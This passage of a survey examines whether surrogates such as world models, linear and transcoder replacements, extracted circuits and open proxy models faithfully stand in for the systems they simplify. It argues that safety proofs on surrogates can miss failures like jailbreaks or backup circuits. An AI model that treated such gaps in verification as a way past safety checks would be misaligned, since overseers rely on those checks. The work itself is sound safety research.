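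Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that matching the controller's responses is a different goal from matching images. Their surrogate has no latents and produces one image per state, so it leaves out all variation in lighting. They trained one version on images alone and another that was also penalized when the controller's command differed from its command on the real image. On MountainCar, a standard control problem about driving up a hill, the penalty reduced the average error in the command from 0.248 to 0.018. The gap between the surrogate's path and the original's fell from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%, although the image error rose slightly. A good RMSE or SSIM is therefore weak evidence that a proof will transfer. These gaps are averages over 20 starting states, not bounds.

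Suppose the verifier has proved the braking system safe when the car is 30 m from an obstacle and moving at 15 m/s. Full braking would stop the car in about 14 m. One evening the sun is 10° below the horizon, which is outside the latent box. The perception network mistakes the dark frames for an empty road, so the controller commands no braking. The car still slows by 2.53 m/s², as the benchmark assumes, but it would need 44 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 8.6 m/s. The proof remains correct, and the failure can't be detected from the command alone, since the command would also be zero on an empty road.

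A program could have detected this case by calculating the sun's altitude from the date, time and location and checking that it was inside the box before relying on the proof. No such check is possible for the GAN's latents. This is the main practical benefit of physical latents, but it is limited to conditions that have a latent. The colour model has none for rain or fog, and its training frames come from a single simulated town. On a foggy day at noon, the sun's altitude is inside the box, so the check would pass even though the proof doesn't cover fog.

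Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their models on simulated frames, and write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". Cai and colleagues likewise say that safety with the generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. In terms of the worst-case transfer argument, verification proves how the surrogate behaves but does not bound its error, even inside the box.

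Some researchers derive the images from geometry instead. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) constructs a map from states to images that verifiers can bound, and proves that the method is sound. The map's assumptions are explicit, so an engineer can inspect them. But Cai and colleagues note that geometric camera models do not apply to complex scenes, where a learned surrogate is most useful.

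### Generators inside robustness requirements

Generative models can also define which changes to a photograph a classifier must tolerate. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, did this for changes such as fog, brightness and blur, which no simple formula describes. For a photograph x, the declared domain is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

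where G is the generator, z is the latent, and μ and σ are networks that set the centre and scale of the latents for that photograph. The verifier joins G to the classifier and checks that the label stays correct for every z of size at most δ. Since σ depends on the photograph and on the generator, the same δ can allow more fog in one photograph than in another. The slanted-digit benchmark mentioned earlier works this way too, and it already appeared in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

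Wu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that connects their type of generator to real images. If the generator's training loss is low enough over the whole population of images, then with high probability each real altered photograph has a latent of size at most α whose generated image lies within a distance β of the photograph. To use this in a transfer argument, an analyst would have to choose δ at least as large as α and also prove that the classifier tolerates a further change of β. The conclusion would still be statistical and would apply only to fog like that in the training data.

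Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They argue that failed proofs help, because an engineer can inspect the counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. For example, an image that looks nothing like fog points to a badly trained generator. This check is useful, but only when a proof fails. If the generator never produces the dense fog that would fool the classifier, the proof succeeds and there is no counterexample to inspect.

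*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) also uses learned models of natural variation to train classifiers, and in some experiments reuses a model on datasets other than the one it was trained on. Reuse saves work, but a proof that relied on it would be using the generator under distribution shift.

### Do failures in the surrogate recur in reality?

A surrogate without a proved error bound can still be useful if the failures it reveals also happen in the real system. Akinwande and colleagues say that studies have shown this, and cite *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026). But that paper uses a world model as an alarm while a robot is working, and measures whether the model becomes uncertain when the robot fails, for example by dropping a cable. It does not look for failures inside the world model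 and then try to reproduce them on the robot.

Better evidence comes from *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which used a video-generating model to test robot controllers. Testers searched the generated videos for unsafe behaviour and then reproduced examples of it on real robots. The model's predicted success rates also correlated strongly with real ones. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report a correlation of 0.989 between scores from their video model and real-world evaluations. Both results support using such models to compare controllers and to find possible failures to test on real robots. But a safety proof also depends on how many real failures never appear in the generated videos, which can't be determined from a list of reproduced failures or a correlation of average scores.

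*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question by comparing seven world models with a conventional robot simulator, which served as the original. The best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's, while a second run of the simulator reached 0.942. The researchers then chose 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a controller's success rate changed sharply. The world models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20° reduced the controller's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

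Choosing pairs with large changes leaves more room to understate a change than to overstate it, so the 95.2% partly reflects the selection. Chance probably doesn't explain the errors, because a second run of the simulator reproduced the changes to within about two percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues tested large video models, not the small generators that verifiers can handle, so their figures don't carry over directly. But a verifier looks for the same boundary between success and failure, and a surrogate that misplaces it could lead to a proof of safety for states from which the real system fails.

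## Simplified layers that match on familiar data

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network reaches its answers, also build surrogates for parts of a network. They replace a component that is hard to read with a simpler one, study the simpler version, and use it to describe the original. Unlike the replacements for GPT-2 layers that Ladner and Althoff checked with a verifier, the surrogates in this section have no proved error bound, and their makers measured agreement with the original only on samples.

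For safety verification, a simplified model must also match the original on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a simplified language model never gives instructions for making a weapon, and a researcher concludes that the original won't either. That conclusion holds only if the two models also agree on prompts that nobody has tried, including new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The simplified model is most useful for these untried prompts, because anyone can check ordinary ones by running the original.

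### Projections, clusters and rare features

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, each position in the text has a query and a key, which are lists of numbers. The more closely a position's query matches an earlier position's key, the more information flows from the earlier position to the later one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), an ordinary feed-forward network, then processes each position separately.

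One way to simplify attention is to project the queries and keys onto a few directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions, called singular vectors, that capture as much of a sample as possible, and the researcher keeps only the first few. Another way is to sort the queries and keys into clusters and replace each query or key with the centre of its cluster.

Both methods can lose a rare but important feature. Suppose a layer adds two independent numbers. The first averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1, and the second is 5 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest. A projection onto one direction keeps the first number and drops the second, because the second's average square is 0.025, compared with 1 for the first.

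The usual measure of fit is explained variance, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the original's output. Here it is 1 − 0.025/1.025, or 97.6%, yet the surrogate is off by 5 on every rare input. If 20% of the inputs in use are of this rare kind, the mean squared error and the variance of the original's output both rise to 5, so the explained variance falls to zero.

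### Tests on brackets and computer code

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early systematic test of such surrogates on unfamiliar inputs. The models' main task was to close brackets. In a balanced string such as ([]{}), each closing bracket must match the most recent one that is still open. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep.

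The original models were small two-layer transformers that learned to compute nesting depth in the first layer and find the most recent unmatched bracket in the second. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. The first projected the queries and keys onto singular vectors computed from 1,000 training strings, and the second replaced them with cluster centres from the same sample. The third, one-hot attention, needed no data and took information only from the best-matching position instead of blending several.

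They then compared the surrogates' predictions with the original model's on four sets of 20,000 strings. The first set used bracket patterns from the training data, filled with different bracket types. The second had new patterns of up to 32 brackets, the third had longer new patterns, and the fourth had deeper nesting. The original model was almost perfect on both sets of new patterns and about 75% accurate on the deeper nesting.

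With only four directions, the projected version matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns it deviated considerably, even though the original still answered correctly. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. Both surrogates made the original look less capable than it was. A version with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified queries and keys preserve coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lose the finer ones the original needs for new strings.

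One-hot attention made the opposite error. It matched the original on new patterns of both lengths but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. The original sometimes attended most to the right bracket but still took in too much information from others, and the surrogate removed that interference. An analyst who relied on the surrogate would have missed some of the original's failures. Underestimating a network can also be unsafe, because a surrogate that loses a harmful skill on new inputs hides the danger.

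The second task was to predict the next character of a computer program. Friedman and colleagues trained larger models on Java functions with up to three levels of nested brackets, then tested them on Java functions with deeper nesting and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. An attention layer in these models has four heads, each with its own queries and keys, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. They counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

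Agreement was consistently lower on the new languages than on Java, but not clearly lower on deeper Java functions. In code written by people, other clues often indicate the right bracket, which may explain why depth mattered less. The gap between Java and the new languages was small for spaces and keywords, and largest for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head to 16 directions reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the new languages. That head seems to copy earlier text, which requires finding exactly the right place.

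Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the surrogates to more varied data might close some of these gaps. The surrogates might still lose features that account for little variance. The models studied were also small, and simplifying several components at once could make the gaps larger.

### A fit that assumes Gaussian inputs

Friedman and colleagues' projections depended on a sample of training strings. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, avoid this dependence by assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with a known mean and covariance. They argue that this stops the surrogate from overfitting to peculiarities of the training data. It also lets them calculate the least-squares fit directly from the network's weights. For a linear surrogate βᵀx + α of a network f, the solution is

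β = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)),

α = E[f(x)] − βᵀE[x].

The difficult part is the covariance between the input and the network's output, which Stein's lemma reduces to the average slope of each neuron's activation function. For a ReLU, this average slope is the probability that the pre-activation is positive. In effect, the fit replaces each ReLU with a straight line of that slope, so a neuron that is active on 30% of inputs gets a slope of 0.3.

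Belrose and Rigg tried this on a network with one hidden layer that classifies MNIST digits. They modelled the images as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit, and found that quadratic surrogates explained over 95% of the variance in the network's output. The full solution for the quadratic fit would need a table of about 95 billion covariances, because 784 pixels give 307,720 squares and products of pairs. They instead started from the solution for a simpler Gaussian and adjusted it on random samples from the mixture. The 95% figure is for the same artificial mixture, so it measures fidelity on familiar inputs.

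An approximation can explain nearly all of the variance in a layer's output and still make large errors on rare inputs. If the input to a ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, the least-squares quadratic explains 97% of the variance in the ReLU's output, but at an input of 5 it returns 7.7 instead of 5.

Belrose and Rigg tested unfamiliar inputs in another experiment. The linear surrogate depends on only ten directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space. They removed these directions from every test image, starting with the most important, and the network's accuracy fell in step with the surrogate's. The network's accuracy dropped below 50% after four removals and to about the level of guessing after all ten, although a person could still read the digits.

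This is good evidence that the network relies on the same directions as the surrogate, even for images unlike the training data. Belrose and Rigg conclude that their surrogates capture how the network behaves outside its training distribution, but the experiment supports only part of that claim. A safety argument usually requires the converse, that changes which don't affect the surrogate don't affect the network either. If an image changes only along the other 774 directions, the linear surrogate's output stays the same, but the network's output may change a great deal.

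Accuracy is also a coarse way to compare two models, since two models that are each right on half of the images could be right on opposite halves and never agree. Removing directions can't increase the sum of an image's squared pixel values, so the experiment provides little evidence about the large inputs on which a quadratic's error grows fastest. Friedman and colleagues used a harder test, comparing individual predictions on inputs chosen without reference to the surrogate.

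### Linear layers in language models

Linear surrogates work surprisingly well for many layers of older language models. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced single MLP layers in six models with linear functions fitted to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh measured the damage using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 20 is as bad as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

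| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (after the first layer) | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513% |

These averages hide large differences between tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median token's prediction loss rose by only 0.003. At the 95th percentile it rose by 0.45, which means the model gave the correct next token about 36% less probability.

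Balogh also tried to predict which tokens need the full layer. A list of 221 such tokens from one set of Wikipedia articles was almost useless on other articles (correlation 0.04) and on fiction (−0.06). Sorting the layer's inputs into 20 clusters did not separate the easy cases from the hard ones either. An analyst therefore has no simple way to declare a domain on which the linear layer is accurate.

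The error also grew on unfamiliar text. Replacing four middle layers of GPT-2 Medium at once raised perplexity by 17.9% on Wikipedia and 36.7% on fiction. Further training on Wikipedia made the simplified model 10.2% better than the original on that text but left it 38.6% worse on fiction. The fiction penalty was almost as large before the further training, although Balogh attributes it to that training.

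In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) examined what linear fits miss in GPT-2 Small. On the 10% of tokens where the linear fit was worst, polynomials of degree 2 to 7 explained at most 6% of the remaining variance in one layer and 26% in another. This is consistent with Belrose and Rigg's 95%, which was for the whole output of a small digit classifier.

In the last layer, seven neurons are active for most tokens. Removing the whole MLP raised perplexity by 10.1% when all seven were active, but by 43.3% when none was, which happened for 2.3% of tokens. The average increase over all tokens was 16.9%, which greatly understates how much the MLP matters in those rare cases. Balogh checked two larger GPT-2 models and did not find this clean pattern in either.

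### Sparse replacement layers

Linear and quadratic surrogates are easy to analyze, but they don't show which concepts a layer uses. A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train transcoders, which are wide layers that approximate an MLP's output with only a few units, called features, active on each token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a particular phrase. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) presents transcoders as a way to get "input-invariant" descriptions, which would explain how a layer works in general as well as on one prompt.

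A cross-layer transcoder extends this idea by letting a feature in one layer contribute directly to the outputs of all later layers. Replacing every MLP with these transcoders produces a replacement model. To analyze a prompt, researchers usually copy the attention patterns from the original model and add an error term at each layer. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms correct for whatever the transcoders miss, so the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt.

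The error term makes the transcoder's output match the layer's by construction, so the match is not evidence of fidelity. Suppose a layer outputs 2.0 on one prompt and its transcoder outputs 1.7, so the error term is 0.3. On another prompt, the layer outputs 1.0 and the transcoder outputs 1.6. Adding the old error term gives 1.9, which is further from the layer's output than the uncorrected 1.6. An exact match would need a new error term of −0.6, which an analyst can calculate only by running the original model on the new prompt.

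Without error terms, researchers have to measure how closely the replacement matches the original model. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, but the test used only the study's own prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports an explained variance of 70% to 80% for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

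The match also depends on how many layers are replaced. For image classifiers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that accuracy stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer.

Different averages can also rank the same surrogates in opposite orders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built an alternative to transcoders that keeps only an MLP's most active neurons and applies one trained linear correction. Transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately, but the sparsified MLP changed the model's predictions less when each surrogate replaced the layer inside the model. Similarly, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that leaving out one term of the training objective kept the reconstruction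 error very low but made the model's predictions diverge further from the original's.

### The same output by a different route

A surrogate can match the original on every training input and still compute the answer differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that returns the absolute value of each of its inputs and a transcoder trained to imitate it. When the training data often repeated the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), the transcoder learned a feature, absent from the original layer, that detected this input as a whole and returned the stored answer.

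The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the stored feature adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and copies the result to the first three outputs. For (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1), but for (0.9, 1, 1) it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) instead of the original's (0.9, 1, 1). Olah removed most of this problem by also training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. He describes the work as very preliminary.

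Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the same property in real language models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all of that similarity came from features that closely copied individual neurons, and the remaining features reached about 0.05 on their own. Olah warns against expecting a perfect match, because neurons that represent several concepts at once blur the original's Jacobian. Still, a surrogate that matches the original's output but has the wrong slopes will start to err as soon as the input changes.

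Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had about a million features, only 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. If the features described the original layer's mechanism, one would expect more of them to recur. Research on sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into features but don't imitate its computation, offers a partial defence. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out in *At the Edge of Understanding* that although individual features differ between training runs, the space they span together is consistent.

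Cross-layer transcoders can skip whole steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built network that checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, then combines the two answers in a second layer. Each input is 1 or −1, so there are 16 possible cases. The transcoder reproduced all 16 perfectly, but it used a lookup table in the first layer and skipped the second.

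When the work appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested testing other numbers, because they cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. For a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, for example, the hand-built network outputs 2, although c and d are equal. Perfect agreement on the 16 cases doesn't determine what the lookup table would return for this input. The post's author replied that two different mechanisms could agree on every input, so faithfulness is the stronger requirement. A safety argument about behaviour needs only agreement, but that agreement must extend to inputs outside the fitting data.

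Few studies have measured sparse surrogates on unfamiliar inputs. Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model and its autoencoders on children's stories without typos, then added typos to the test stories. When every word contained a typo, the autoencoder for one layer used almost 30% more features. Its reconstruction error also often rose on unfamiliar text. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested new combinations of familiar concepts. The training data paired concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. Sparse autoencoders failed to recover the underlying concepts, whereas a slower method that solves a new optimization problem for each input succeeded. Friedman and colleagues similarly tested their surrogates on new patterns of familiar brackets.

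### Open models as surrogates for closed ones

When outside researchers can reach a model only through a company's interface, they can't replace its layers. They may study an open model instead and assume that the closed one works the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. It excluded Claude and GPT-5 models, whose interfaces reveal no probabilities.

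Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. For each model, they recorded how strongly it favoured one answer over the other, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much that preference changed. Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the preferences, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Two models can therefore agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text.

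Part of this difference comes from pooling all the questions. If both models favour "yes" on one group of questions and "no" on the other, their preferences correlate strongly even when the variation within each group is unrelated. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the medians were much closer, at 0.498 for preferences and 0.428 for sentence deletions. Where both models also answered correctly, the median for preferences was only 0.214, below the 0.559 for sentence deletions. High overall agreement on answers is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate explains the original.

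Chlenski and colleagues then used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o. In the third of questions where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the other questions, Qwen succeeded only 47% of the time. Its success rate was no higher on the questions where it was most confident of its answer.

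## Extracted programs proved equivalent on a declared set of prompts

Researchers only measured how well the linear layers and transcoders in the previous section agreed with the original network. A few researchers have instead tried to prove properties of the mechanisms inside transformers. They usually start from a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that still performs some task when everything else is switched off. The circuit is a surrogate for the network, and a short program describing the circuit is a further surrogate.

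*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues) uses reverse-engineering to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of K numbers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) attempts proofs about a mechanism in a language model the size of GPT-2.

### What the solver has to find

Somani studies two main tasks. In quote closing, the model must end a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. In bracket type, it must choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task compares only two candidate tokens. If F gives token t the score F_t(x) on prompt x, its decision d(F, x) is the candidate with the higher score. A model can therefore pass even if it scores some other token above both candidates, as long as it scores the correct candidate above the incorrect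 one.

An SMT solver determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. To compare a circuit C with a program P on a declared domain D, the analyst uses the solver to search for a counterexample, an x in D with d(C, x) ≠ P(x). If none exists, C and P are equivalent on D.

Somani tries this in three ways: encoding the circuit itself for the solver, checking the program against a small network that imitates the circuit, and installing the program inside the model.

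### Encoding the circuit directly

The direct route needs a network whose operations a solver can handle. Somani trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, replacing the usual attention weighting, activation function and normalization with versions that are easier to encode. The quote circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit had six. The solver proved each correct on all 128 sequences in its domain. Somani points out that running the circuits on those sequences would prove the same thing, so the result mainly shows that the encoding works.

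With GPT-2's 768 numbers at each position, the direct approach is intractable for the solver because attention multiplies unknowns together. It multiplies queries by keys, then multiplies the resulting weights by the values.

### Checking the program against a surrogate network

A surrogate network avoids the difficult attention formulas. *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), an earlier post on the same project, describes the steps:

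1. Take a small circuit that somebody has already extracted for one behaviour.
2. Train a tiny ReLU network to match the circuit on every input in a finite domain, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a small alphabet.
3. Search for a short program built from templates such as counters, toggles and small state machines.
4. Ask the solver for an input in the domain on which the program and the ReLU network differ.

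To carry the result over to the full model, the analyst must show that the model agrees with the circuit, the circuit with the ReLU network, and the ReLU network with the program, all on the same domain. The solver proves only the last agreement. The analyst has to check the other two by running the networks on every input in the domain.

For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved the program equivalent throughout the domain. The quote-tracking program also matched every example used to fit or select it, but the solver disproved its equivalence with a three-token input: an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. On that input, the circuit and the ReLU network both output a single quote, while the program output a double quote.

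The program's answer appears correct, since the only open quotation starts with a double quote. The program described the task better than it described the circuit, so an analyst who trusted it would have missed the circuit's mistake. Friedman and colleagues saw the same kind of error when their one-hot attention surrogate did better than the original model on deeply nested brackets. The solver could find the circuit's mistake only because the input was in the domain. The refutation also covers only the templates Somani tried, so a different program might still match the circuit.

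### Sparse circuits on new prompts

Somani next looked for quote and bracket circuits in a model of GPT-2's size, which was trained with the modified attention and activation functions and whose normalization layers were later removed. A pilot test found circuits that seemed exact on 128 prompts, but those prompts were 16 templates repeated eight times. Somani then ran three rounds more carefully, testing the chosen circuits once per round on new prompts and then adding those prompts to the development set for the next round.

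| Development prompts | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The quote circuit in the last round had 17 connections. The bracket circuit was exact, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model. Both tasks require the model to find the opening mark and copy its type, so the bracket task isn't obviously harder. Somani concludes that the model spreads the bracket computation over more of its parts.

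A perfect score on new prompts is still limited evidence. If the 512 prompts were a random sample, a circuit that made no errors on them could still fail on up to about 0.6% of similar prompts. A deliberate search may also find failures much worse than the average error. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for failures in a well-known circuit that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". It found that the circuit's output could be very different from the full model's, even on inputs from the original task. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the circuit did better than the full model on variants of these prompts, so it was a poor guide to the model's weaknesses.

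For small image networks, a verifier can prove that a circuit agrees with the full network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) bounds the difference between the two for every image in a small region, much as Ladner and Althoff did for GPT-2 layers. Circuits chosen with the verifier always stayed within the allowed difference, while those chosen by sampling did so in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but they took much longer to find. On CIFAR-10, the average size rose from 16.5 filters to 19.2, and the time to find a circuit from 0.23 seconds to about 50 minutes. These proofs apply to the unmodified network, but only near the chosen images.

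### Installing the program in the model

To get a proof at GPT-2's size, Somani stopped trying to generalize to new prompts and limited the proof to the 1,280 distinct prompts from the last round. Half need a single quote and half a double quote.

The quote circuit used two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0. For each head, a search found a short program that selects which earlier positions to attend to, based on the tokens and their positions. The program replaced the head's comparison of queries and keys whenever the model ran. This removed the products that the solver could not handle, but the model now got 23 of the 1,280 prompts wrong.

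Retraining the whole model corrected these errors but made the programs irrelevant, because removing both of them no longer changed any of the model's decisions. Somani therefore went back and froze every parameter outside the two program heads. With those heads switched off, nothing that the training changed can affect the output, so the training can't create a new route around them. This version answered all 1,280 prompts correctly. Head 9.0 turned out to be unnecessary, and the final circuit was a chain with three connections:

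token embeddings → first MLP layer → program head 7.11 → scores for the two quote marks.

Somani proved four properties of this circuit on the 1,280 prompts:

- **Equivalence:** it always chooses the correct quote mark.
- **Invariance:** its choice doesn't depend on specified irrelevant differences between prompts.
- **Necessity:** removing any one of the three connections changes its answer on 640 prompts.
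- **Robustness:** its choice stays the same if every number in its final internal vector changes by up to 0.01.

The necessity result adds little for a chain. Cutting any connection stops information about the prompt from reaching the output, so the circuit gives the same answer to every prompt and is wrong on half of them.

The robustness result covers infinitely many cases, so running the prompts couldn't establish it. Let m be the correct mark's lead over the other mark, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the weights that turn the i-th internal number into the two scores. Changing every internal number by at most ε changes the lead by at most ε × Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|. The choice is therefore safe as long as

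ε < m / Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|.

For example, a lead of 3 and a sum of 150 would give a limit of 0.02. The smallest limit among the 1,280 prompts was about 0.015. However, the limits apply to changes in numbers inside the circuit, and rewording a prompt could change those numbers by much more.

The whole verification took 67 seconds, whereas an earlier encoding took about 494 seconds to build the formulas for one prompt. The program fixes where the head attends, so each prompt reduces to exact arithmetic and the solver doesn't need to search.

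The solver also found a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts, in an older set of synthetic inputs with at most three tokens. Somani kept it on record to show the limit of the claim. The counterexample is consistent with the proof, but it shows that the circuit doesn't behave correctly on every short input and that nothing signals the failure.

### The altered model and its original

The proof applies to a model that Somani altered to make the proof possible. In the altered model, head 7.11 follows a written rule, and training adjusted the remaining weights to fit. Somani doesn't claim that the original head followed this rule, or that the unmodified model contains a three-connection quote circuit. Engineers could avoid this mismatch by deploying the altered model, much as encrypted services deploy their polynomial networks. The alteration seems to reduce general language ability only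 slightly, raising perplexity on web text from 24.67 to 25.57.

Even for the altered model, the robustness proof covers only the circuit with everything else switched off. In use, the rest of the model also contributes to the output, so the proof doesn't cover the full model. The full model's perfect score on the 1,280 prompts is a measurement.

The original model had another way to close quotes. When Somani switched off heads 7.11 and 9.0 before installing any programs, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly (98.1%). Guessing would give about 640. Switching off the whole selected circuit reduced the score to 710, so the backup route probably shares some of the circuit's other parts. The backup remains in the altered model because training left it frozen.

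If the two heads helped a model give harmful instructions, an engineer might remove them after a proof had shown exactly what they did. With a backup as good as this one, the model would still give the instructions almost every time. A proof that the heads never help with such requests would not rule out harmful instructions either, because other parts of the model could produce them.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

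As with transcoders, a circuit that matches the network on every test input may not show how the network computes its answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They listed all of its circuits, and 85 reproduced the function perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

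Language models show similar redundancy. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the main character often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In one model, copying all 12 changed the preferred answer on 10 questions, and on 3 of those, either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough to change it. The same was true of 7 of 10 questions in a second model and 7 of 8 in a third.

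Researchers disagree about how much the differences between circuits matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections but appeared to do the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

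Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, instead varied the analyst's choices, such as how to switch off components and how to score a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two analysts with different but defensible settings would file different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

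The two studies don't directly conflict, because one varied the inputs and the other varied the method of analysis. Mahale's result is more worrying for safety evidence, since different teams will make different choices about method, but it comes from one task in GPT-2 Small.

### What a bounded proof is good for

Somani accepts that running the model is enough to check its decisions on 1,280 prompts. The proof is useful for the other properties, such as robustness, and for its precise record of what was checked. In *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Somani defends the wider aim of building partial descriptions of a model that are "exact where they apply". Somani compares this to software, where engineers can prove that particular routines handle memory safely even though nobody can prove that the Chrome browser will never crash. An explanation also doesn't have to be unique,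 as long as it is enough to predict and control the behaviour within the stated domain.

This is a reasonable defence, and it avoids the overstatement in the dispute over image certificates. An exact claim about a small domain is also easier to check and correct than a vague claim about the whole model. But the comparison with software makes the current results look stronger than they are. A useful proof about a browser routine covers a broad class of inputs, including ones nobody has listed, whereas the quote proof covers only 1,280 prompts. A proof limited to listed inputs would be more useful for a component that can receive only a small, known set of them.

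According to the essay, a formal search should also reveal any route around the verified mechanism. In the GPT-2-sized model, Somani found the backup by switching off heads and measuring the result. The proof covered only the isolated circuit, so it could not have revealed the backup. To rule out other routes, a solver would have to analyze the full model, which is still too difficult.

For now, the method is probably most useful for disproving explanations. The quote-tracking program scored perfectly on its examples, but one three-token input showed that it was wrong. Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by running the original circuit on it, without trusting the surrogate network or the solver.

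## Small monitors trained to imitate larger judges

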